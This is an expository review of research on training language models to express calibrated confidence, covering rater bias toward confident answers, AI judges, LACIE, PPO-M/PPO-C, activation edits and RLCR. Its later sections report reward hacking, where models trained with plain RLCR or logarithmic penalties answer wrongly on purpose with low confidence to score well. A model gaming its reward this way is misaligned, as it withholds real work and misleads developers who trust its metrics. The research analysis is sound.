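An "unsure" button helps a lot if nearly all the raters who can't tell use it, but not much if only half do. Such high use is hard to achieve because a confident answer may also make raters feel sure of their own verdict. Similarly, confident advisors made people less likely to buy feedback in Sah and colleagues' study. No one has yet measured the button's effect on confidence bias in the rating studies described here.

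Instead of a button, developers could ask raters how sure they are of each choice. The usual training loss would waste this information. As *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) explains, it turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. The paper recommends training on the percentages with a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If q is the rater's stated probability that answer A is better, the loss is

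(σ(reward of A − reward of B) − q)²

The best-fitting reward gap is then 0.04 for a 51% preference and 4.6 for a 99% preference. A rater's slight lean towards the surer answer would have little effect on the reward, but a rater who felt 99% sure because of the answer's tone would still strongly distort it.

Consistency checks have a similar gap, because a rater who always favours confident answers is consistent and would pass. The checks can still change results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. One check they propose, which repeats an item in different words, could be adapted to catch raters who favour confidence. Developers could show a rater the same pair twice and move the hedge from one answer to the other. If the rater switches answers when the hedge moves, the rater is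 judging tone.

### Can AI raters check whether confidence fits?

Developers can give an AI rater detailed instructions and have it apply them to every answer. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, do this in a system that builds preference data. Thirty open models write answers, sometimes under an instruction to admit doubt with phrases such as "I guess". A large language model then rates answers from 1 to 5 using several rubrics. The one for honesty asks whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness:

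| Score | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Right and confident, or precise about which parts are doubtful |
| 4 | Right but unconfident |
| 3 | "I don't know", or confident with minor errors |
| 2 | Entirely wrong but unconfident, or confident with major errors |
| 1 | Entirely wrong and confident |

This puts plain and hedged answers in the order that Fein and colleagues recommend, but the distances between the scores matter too. Suppose an answer is either entirely right, with probability p, or entirely wrong, and the AI rater can tell. The expected scores are:

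- confident: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p
- hedged: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p
- "I don't know": 3

The confident answer, the hedged answer and "I don't know" all score 3 when the answer has a 50% chance of being right. Above 50%, the confident answer scores highest, and below it "I don't know" does. A hedge on the whole answer never scores highest, and only hedges about particular parts of an answer can earn a 5. Training a chatbot on this rubric alone would reward it for admitting ignorance when it was probably wrong, which is an improvement on the reward models described earlier. But it would also reward the chatbot for sounding sure of an answer with a 55% chance of being right.

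The AI rater also has to be able to tell whether an answer is correct. Its prompt includes the question and the answer but no reference answer, and it has to reply with a single number, so it can't write out any checks. The three models that Melikidze and colleagues compared for this job scored between 69% and 85% on the factual questions in RewardBench2. A confident wrong answer gets a 5 if the rater mistakes it for a correct one. The main experiments compared ways of choosing which answers to rate, so they don't isolate the rubric's effect on calibration.

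Instructions may not remove an AI rater's bias either. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested several prompting methods on AI judges that marked down hedged answers. Some helped, but none solved the problem.

### Training against a simulated listener

Another approach is to judge an answer by what it leads a listener to believe. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models to produce answers that a listener accepts when they are right and rejects when they are wrong. Their method works as follows:

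1. A model called the speaker writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, with an instruction to express its confidence.
2. A program compares each answer with the answer key.
3. A second model, the listener, estimates how likely it would be to accept each answer. It sees the text with the actual answer blanked out, so it has to go by how sure the speaker sounds.
4. The researchers count an answer as accepted if the listener's probability is above the median.
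5. They pair up answers to the same question and use DPO to train the speaker to prefer the better one.

Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one count as equally good outcomes for the listener to reach. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. The speaker therefore gains by sounding sure when it is likely to be right and unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

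Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had five human annotators judge answers from a Mistral 7B model before and after this training. They left out questions that the annotators could already answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

The share of wrong answers that people accepted fell from about three quarters to about two fifths, and they accepted nearly as many right answers as before. This is the only test in this section in which a method made people less likely to accept a chatbot's errors. The test was small, with five annotators and fewer than 80 answers in each condition, and it covered only trivia.

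The simulated listener seems to matter, because rewarding correct answers does not by itself teach a model to say when it is unsure. The researchers also trained models without a listener, only to prefer right answers to wrong ones. For the Mistral model, they measured how well the listener's acceptance probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 before training, 0.58 after training on correctness alone, and 0.74 when training included the listener.

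The method needs an answer key, so it doesn't help with rating answers that nobody can check. The listener is a 7-billion-parameter model, so the speaker could also learn phrases that sway that model more than they sway people. The human test suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for trivia.

### Teaching the reward model to match confidence to quality

Leng and colleagues tried two methods that don't need an answer key. Both use ratings that developers already have, and treat answers that raters liked as deserving confidence.

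PPO-M changes the reward model. The researchers take pairs of answers in which raters clearly preferred one, and make two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. They then train an existing reward model further with this loss:

loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

R is the reward. The loss is small when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence on the chosen answer and below it on the rejected one. A reward model that adds two points for high confidence on every answer has a loss of 2.25. One that ignores confidence has a loss of 1.39, and one that adds two points for high confidence on chosen answers and subtracts two on rejected ones has a loss of 0.25. Training therefore pushes a biased reward model to make its reward for confidence depend on the answer.

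PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, has the reward model score what remains, and adjusts the score:

adjusted reward = score + w × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and w is 2. The running average tracks recent scores, with each new batch counting for 10%. If the old average is 0.9 and the new batch averages 1.9, it becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1.0. An answer that scores 1.6 and states 90% confidence then earns 1.6 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.08. The same calculation gives the other rewards:

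| Score without the confidence statement | Reward if it states 90% | Reward if it states 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.08 | 1.24 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.76 |

Confidence raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers that of a below-average one. But the adjustment grows linearly with confidence, so the chatbot always does best by stating 100% if it expects the answer to score above average and 0% if it expects it to score below. Scoring advisors by absolute distance instead of squared distance has the same flaw.

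Both methods nevertheless reduced calibration error. In the best-known result, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO-M and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Compared with a model trained on the same prompts with an ordinary reward model, its expected calibration error was 6.44 percentage points lower and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Its scores on two tests of general chat ability were close to those of ordinary PPO.

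Even after this improvement, the model was still very overconfident. When it had to answer the maths problems without working them out first, it was right only 12% of the time, and its ECE was 0.84. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have been about 96%. The same calculation gives 99% for ordinary PPO, a difference a user would hardly notice.

Better calibration also didn't always make the model's stated confidence a better guide to which answers to check. On common-sense questions answered directly, PPO-M cut the ECE from 0.17 to 0.12, but the AUC fell from 0.58 to 0.56. PPO-C did better, cutting the ECE to 0.05 without changing the AUC. Both methods moved the stated confidence closer to the model's overall accuracy.

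Both methods also deal only with confidence scores requested in the prompt, and Leng and colleagues' results don't show whether the models became more likely to say "I'm not sure" in ordinary answers.

### Does "preferred" mean "correct"?

PPO-M and PPO-C assume that an answer's popularity is a fair guide to whether it deserves confidence. This is doubtful even if raters judge perfectly, because a comparison shows only which answer is better. When both answers are wrong, PPO-M still teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on the chosen one.

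Suppose raters always pick the right answer when exactly one of the two is right, and the two answers are right or wrong independently. On a hard subject where each answer has a 30% chance of being right, both are wrong in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, so PPO-M would encourage high confidence on chosen answers that are wrong about half the time. On an easy subject where each answer has a 90% chance of being right, 81% of the rejected answers are right, and PPO-M would encourage low confidence on them. This would make models overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that Michael and colleagues found in models anyway. Leng and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores, but an answer can be much better than the alternative and still be wrong.

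The problem is worse with real raters. If they chose the worse answer because it was assertive, PPO-M will reward higher confidence in that answer. The method can remove a reward model's general bias toward high confidence scores, but it can't correct raters' errors about which answers are good.

Another problem with PPO-C is that it compares each score with an average over many different prompts. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 1.6 on a history question may not mean the same as 1.6 on a poem. An answer could earn a bonus for confidence just because the reward model scores all answers to that kind of prompt highly.

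Comparing confidence with the truth would avoid these problems. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) outlines a penalty equal to the distance between a model's confidence and the outcome, but notes that open-ended answers usually have no answer key. As substitutes, it suggests measuring how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly and how much several models disagree. But models that share a misconception would agree with one another and so look well informed. The penalty also uses plain distance, so it has the same flaw as PPO-C.

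### Removing hedging from the reward model's calculations

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from those. If hedging shifts the activations in a consistent direction, developers can find that direction and cancel the shift:

1. Feed the reward model many answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the same answers without the hedge.
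2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the hedging direction p.
3. For each new answer with activations h, subtract the part of h that lies along p:

new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

With only two activations, h = (3, 2) and p = (0, 1), full removal (α = 1) gives (3, 0) and half strength (α = 0.5) gives (3, 1). The reward model then computes its score from what is left. For most of their benchmarks, the researchers built the direction from only 500 examples.

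The correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging a right answer, which had averaged 22.6 percentage points of accuracy. Afterwards, the loss was less than 2 points for every model, and two models became slightly more accurate when the right answer contained a hedge. These are the results for Skywork-Llama-8B, averaged over the four benchmarks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer | 5% | 60% |
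| Preferred a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one | 46% | 72% |
| Preferred the plain version of a right answer, when it could identify the right answer | 98% | 65% |
| Preferred the plain version of a right answer, when it could not | 94% | 39% |

The last two rows show that, after the correction, the reward model preferred plain wording mostly when it could answer the question, so its treatment of hedges came to reflect its own knowledge. The correction used no information about which answers were right. This suggests that the reward model already had some information about which questions it could answer, but a general bias against hedging had masked it.

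The researchers made a separate correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, this time removing a direction for each level. It changed the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether the model had ranked the right answer first:

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
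| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues expected something like this. The directions mostly contain bias in a reward model that crudely favors high confidence, but in one that already links confidence to correctness, they also contain useful information, which removal discards. Half strength looks like the safer choice, since it didn't lower the correlation for any of the five models. But to find the best setting for a new reward model, a developer still has to test it on questions with known answers.

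Neither correction did much harm to the reward models' general judgment. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1% after the researchers removed the hedging direction and was about the same after they removed the confidence levels.

Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with either correction, so their results show only that reward models can score hedges more sensibly. Training a chatbot is a harder test, because it reinforces any responses that the corrected reward model still scores too highly. Hedging can take many forms besides "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and a chatbot might learn confident wording that the correction doesn't cover.

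### Could the correction go too far?

Attempts to remove biases from reward models have overcorrected before. Developers trained newer models on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, and some of these models now penalise length instead. In Fein and colleagues' tests, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a right answer to a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy.

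Training could also make a chatbot hedge too much. After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a right answer about a third of the time, even when it could identify the answer as right. On those questions, training would push a chatbot to hedge things it knows. Since training can magnify small differences in reward, a slight preference for hedging could produce a chatbot that hedges nearly everything. Users would then probably learn to ignore the hedges.

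Training with a simulated listener can make a model answer fewer questions. The share of trivia questions that the Mistral model left unanswered rose from 0.8% to 25%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its score for being informative fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The model seems to have been selective, because the questions it declined were mostly ones that the original model tended to get wrong. Versions of Llama 3 that had already been trained as chatbots declined much less often, at 8% or below. The training scheme treats a wrong answer that the listener accepts as worse than a right answer that the listener rejects, which suits medical questions better than trivia.

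The same training also made some confident answers more emphatic. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the model gave the right month, stated 100% confidence and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this off-putting. It could also be risky outside trivia, because a model trained to sound dismissive when its confidence is high will be especially persuasive if that confidence is misplaced.

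A subtler failure is to reward hedging that is only for show. A chatbot could open with "every case is different" and then state the wrong dose of a medicine as fact. A rater or reward model that rewarded any sign of modesty would favor this answer, even though the hedge doesn't address the dose. Fein and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate 257 pairs of answers on which removing the hedging direction had changed a reward model's preference. The newly preferred answers scored 3.29 for expressed uncertainty on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 2.40 for the others, but this doesn't show that they hedged the right claims. The honesty rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is better in principle, because it gives a higher score for identifying which part of an answer is uncertain than for expressing general doubt.

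Developers can detect empty hedging by comparing the accuracy of hedged and plain answers. Suppose two chatbots each get 70 of 100 questions right and hedge on 50 of them. The first is right on 35 of its hedged answers and 35 of its plain ones, so its hedges don't help users find the errors. The second is right on 23 of its hedged answers and 47 of its plain ones, so a user who checks only the hedged answers will catch 27 of the 30 errors. Developers can't distinguish these chatbots by counting hedges or by asking raters which one sounds more honest.

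## Does rewarding correct outcomes produce calibrated models?

When a question has an answer key, developers can use a program instead of human raters to reward the model for correct answers. Raters' preference for confident wording then can't affect the reward. But this doesn't make a model calibrated, because a correct answer earns the same reward however confident the model sounded.

### Why an answer key is not enough

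Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If its answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is p whether it claims to be 10% sure or 100% sure. "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues criticize benchmarks for the same reason.

A reward that ignores confidence could leave calibration unchanged, but models trained with one often become more confident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues at MIT trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with right-or-wrong rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other sets of questions, the model's accuracy barely changed (53.3% before training and 53.9% after), but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. After training,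 its AUC was 0.50, meaning its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar change in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. During right-or-wrong training on maths problems, its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

The effect isn't universal. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, its ECE on other questions only rose from 0.28 to 0.29. Feedback while the model works also seems to matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without tools on questions they got wrong either way. Average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.88 without tools and 0.95 after training with a search engine. On maths problems, it was 0.97 without tools and 0.89 after training with a code interpreter. The researchers suggest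 that the model can tell something is wrong when a program crashes, while a search almost always returns something, relevant or not.

### How RLCR rewards calibration

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

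reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². With a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the two rewards compare as follows:

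| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0 |

Under RLCR, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right receives an average reward of p², so the reward still increases with accuracy. Raising p from 60% to 70% raises the average reward from 0.36 to 0.49. Even an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right receives 0.01 on average. RLCR therefore teaches a model to label its guesses as guesses rather than stay silent when it is unsure.

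The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only that penalty, its accuracy fell to zero.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can reward deliberate errors

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it is riskier as a training reward. It penalizes a right answer by −ln(q) and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q), and either penalty can grow without limit. If a right answer still earns 1, an honest model's expected reward is

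p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. By this formula, answering wrong on purpose earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Raising the reward for a right answer to 5 would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward would remove it. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so with that penalty a reward of 1 for a right answer is enough to remove the threshold.

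To demonstrate the problem, Damani and colleagues trained models to guess which of five options a random process would pick next. The models could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty did so almost every time and had zero accuracy, compared with 34.4% for the one trained with the Brier penalty. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%).

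Pavlenko and colleagues found that models trained on maths with a single reward combining correctness and a logarithmic calibration penalty often ended up refusing to answer and stating extremely low confidence. They avoided this by rewarding the solution only for correctness and the confidence statement only for calibration, so that the model couldn't improve its calibration score by making its solution worse. Trained this way with the logarithmic score, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03 on a maths test, although it learned more slowly than with the Brier score.

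### How well does RLCR work?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and 15,000 maths problems. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested each model on the kind of question it had trained on and on several other kinds:

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other kinds | ECE, other kinds |
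|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths, right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The AUC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 with right-or-wrong training to 0.69, so RLCR did more than lower every confidence level by the same amount. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reflect. Prompting the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty cut its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

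On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR models' calibration errors were still large, and the HotpotQA model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Average calibration scores can also be misleading. On a common-sense test where every method got about 90% right, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards looked well calibrated only because it reported 85% to 100% confidence on every question.

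Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on maths problems and found a higher price in accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy on maths, right-or-wrong | Accuracy on maths, RLCR | ECE on other subjects, right-or-wrong | ECE on other subjects, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.53 | 0.28 |

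Lee and Lee were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to make RLCR perform well. Even so, RLCR cut the ECE on unfamiliar subjects by about half in all three of their models, which confirms the main finding. Their own version also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning, and penalizes high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. It reduced the ECE on other subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19 and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

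### Penalizing wrong answers so that abstaining can pay

Another approach is to let the model decline to answer. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks can also serve as a training reward. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), so the model should expect to gain by answering only when its confidence is above t. With t = 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

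Developers who choose a penalty for wrong answers also choose, perhaps without meaning to, how confident a model must be before answering scores better than abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) notes that scoring +1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong sets this threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. A medical service might want 95%, which requires a penalty of 19. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a developer who wants a different threshold generally has to retrain the model or switch to another model.

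An alternative is to state the threshold in the prompt and train one model on many thresholds. Early results are poor. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one experiment in which the model's decisions hardly depended on the stated threshold, and another in which a model responded only weakly to the stated penalty. It also cites a case where training collapsed and the model always abstained. More fundamentally, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, the rule gives a model an incentive to act on its chance of being right but doesn't ensure that it can estimate that chance accurately.

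*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows how to build rewards for stated confidence by combining this rule's rewards at many thresholds, and RLCR's reward can be built this way. Multiplying the rule's rewards by 1 − t doesn't change the best decision, and gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. We can treat a model that states confidence q as answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at the others. Averaging its rewards over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, as in RLCR. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once, and the user can choose one afterwards.

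That may be why rewarding abstention produced worse calibration than RLCR in Damani and colleagues' comparison. They trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then required it to answer and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, against 0.03 for RLCR. This isn't quite a fair test of abstention, because the model had only practised deciding whether its chance of being right was above 50%, and abstention can be useful without a precise number. But a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them during training, and so stop improving.

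### When giving up earns as much as being right

The derivation of RLCR shows which behaviour earns the most, but not whether training will find it. At a stated confidence of q, being right instead of wrong adds

[1 − (1 − q)²] − (−q²) = 2q

Under this reward, a right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one at 100% confidence, 0.2 more at 10%, and nothing more at 0%. A model that states 0% therefore has no incentive to find the right answer, and a model that is always wrong has no incentive to state more than 0%. Training can get stuck with a model that is always wrong and states 0%, even though answering correctly with high confidence would earn much more.

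Xuan and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models to answer questions with a search engine. They tested the models on 1,000 factual questions from a set that they hadn't used in training. The third reward in this table is the researchers' fix:

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Right-or-wrong | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| | RLCR | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| | Margin-based | 36.6% | 0.192 |
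| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong | 40.7% | 0.441 |
| | RLCR | 24.4% | 0.050 |
| | Margin-based | 40.9% | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | Right-or-wrong | 42.2% | 0.287 |
| | RLCR | 33.1% | 0.036 |
| | Margin-based | 41.8% | 0.106 |

RLCR produced by far the lowest ECEs but greatly reduced accuracy. A model can easily achieve a low ECE by getting most questions wrong and reporting low confidence in its answers. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking.

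The proposed fix guarantees that any right answer earns more than any wrong one. With both of its adjustable weights set to 1, a right answer given with confidence q earns 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] and a wrong one earns −q², which is RLCR with twice the reward for being right. The best report is still q = p, the model's actual chance of being right. But a right answer now earns 1 + 2q more than a wrong one given with the same confidence, so being right is rewarded even at zero confidence. If a developer sets the two weights to different values, the best report is no longer exactly p, which reintroduces some miscalibration.

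Across three tests and three models, the margin-based reward usually produced higher accuracy than right-or-wrong training, and was never more than 0.7 points below it. Its ECE was always lower. Plain RLCR reduced accuracy in eight of the nine cases. Damani and colleagues saw no such collapse on HotpotQA, where they gave the model the paragraphs instead of having it search for them. The risk of collapse probably depends on how often the model succeeds early in training.

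### Training can't reward a confidence level the model never states

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the model's own answers. If the model almost never outputs "40% sure", training can almost never reward it for doing so, even where 40% would have scored higher. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that training pushes a model towards or away from each confidence level in proportion to how often the model uses that level. In samples from three open models, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence.

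During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUC did not improve, because the model mostly shifted between a few commonly used confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy on a hard maths test was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

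1. The model answers each question 50 times.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 (if the answer was right) or 0 (if it was wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers were right, the targets are 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones.
3. The researchers pick equal numbers of answers for each target, so that the model practises the whole range.
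4. The model learns the target confidence from every answer, but learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Accuracy rose by nearly two points on both.

### Rewarding reliability across many questions

Someone using a model might want it to answer as many questions as possible while getting no more than 5% of those wrong, and to pass the rest to a person. For this to work, the model must assign higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct, especially among its most confident answers. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to half of its answers, and 90% of those are correct. It is calibrated on those answers, but if it never assigns higher confidence, no cut-off will give the user an error rate of 5%.

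Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in models trained with RLCR, which mostly stated round numbers. Their method, CARE, pools 384 answers to different questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of several error limits, it finds the lowest confidence cut-off that keeps errors among the answers above it within the limit. CARE rewards right answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it, and penalizes the reverse. It also rewards the model for using a wide range of numbers.

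They measured the share of questions that a user could accept with at most 5% errors:

| Training and test | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on maths | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on other subjects | 12.3% | 23.6% |

Much of the gain on maths came from using more distinct confidence values. The share fell from 42.4% to 20.1% without the reward for spreading confidence across the scale, and to 16.3% without the cut-off rewards. CARE is also less dependable than the table suggests. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, the share on maths rose only from 0% to 0.7%, though it rose from 0% to 37.7% at a 10% error limit.

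Rodriguez and Rohrbach blame rewards that score each answer separately for pushing confidence towards 0 or 1. This criticism doesn't quite fit RLCR's rule, because the expected reward is highest when the model states p, the real chance that its answer is correct. A model that always stated p exactly would also rank its answers as well as its knowledge allowed. But the rule offers little reward for precision. Stating 90% when the real chance is 94% lowers the expected reward by only 0.04² = 0.0016, which could easily be lost among much larger differences in reward during training. Yet a four-point error can determine whether a user with a 5% error limit accepts an answer.

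### Most advice has no answer key

All these methods require a way to check whether an answer is right. Even in maths, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors by the checking program could destabilize training. A model trained this way learns to estimate the chance that the checker will accept its answer. If the checker is unreliable, this can differ from the chance that the answer is right.

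Many requests to chatbots have no single right answer. A letter to a landlord can be persuasive or tactless, but no program can mark it right or wrong. Xuan and colleagues tested only short factual answers and maths, and say that their method doesn't address open-ended tasks such as writing long reports. For some advice, such as a forecast, the outcome becomes known later.

Long factual answers are an intermediate case because a single answer, such as a biography, may contain 30 claims, some right and some wrong. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that confidence has to match correctness for each claim. If training gives each biography a single reward, differences in reward mostly reflect which claims the biographies contain rather than how well they express doubt about them. The paper's solution is to build pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidence, and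 train the model to prefer the better calibrated one. This isolates confidence well, but a person or an automated system still has to check every claim.

### Does a calibrated number lead to calibrated prose?

RLCR scores the confidence that a model reports as a number in a labelled field, while chatbots mostly express confidence through wording. A model could learn to write "0.4" in the field and still state the answer without hedging in the text. Damani and colleagues scored only the number, so their results don't show whether the wording changed.

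Models can be trained directly to express confidence in words. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* includes a version of RLCR in which the model says "low", "medium" or "high". With the extra fine-tuning, this version's ECE was 0.159 on maths and 0.203 on other subjects, compared with 0.086 and 0.182 for percentages. Three words convey less information than a hundred numbers, but most of the benefit on unfamiliar subjects remained. The model still gives these words as labels after its answer rather than hedging within it.

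Natural hedges are harder to score because people read them differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence. In the paper, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to express confidence in words improved its calibration, with the average of people's readings as the standard. A model can be calibrated to that average and still mislead a reader who takes "I believe" to mean more confidence than most people do.

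Developers could also add hedges after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that looks up hedges matching a target confidence and has a language model rewrite the answer to fit them. This could express RLCR's numerical confidence in words without retraining the model. But the system relies on a group of language models to estimate how sure each hedge sounds, and their estimates may not match how sure it sounds to people.

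### Would later preference training undo the gain?

Preference training after RLCR could again reward the model for sounding more confident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard post-training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers don't measure it.

But that is a general argument, not a test of preference training on a model that had already learned calibration through RLCR. Calibration might last if the answers rated later rarely include stated percentages. The percentages might also stay calibrated while the prose grows more confident. A direct test would give one copy of an RLCR model ordinary preference training and another copy the same training with ratings balanced between hedged and plain answers, then compare each copy's percentages and wording before and after.

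Until someone runs that test, it is safer to train for calibration last. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that this can work. When they applied RLCR to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, its ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.48 to 0.20 on other questions. With Qwen3-8B, the ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.34 to 0.23, so a late round of RLCR may not fully correct a model's existing miscalibration.

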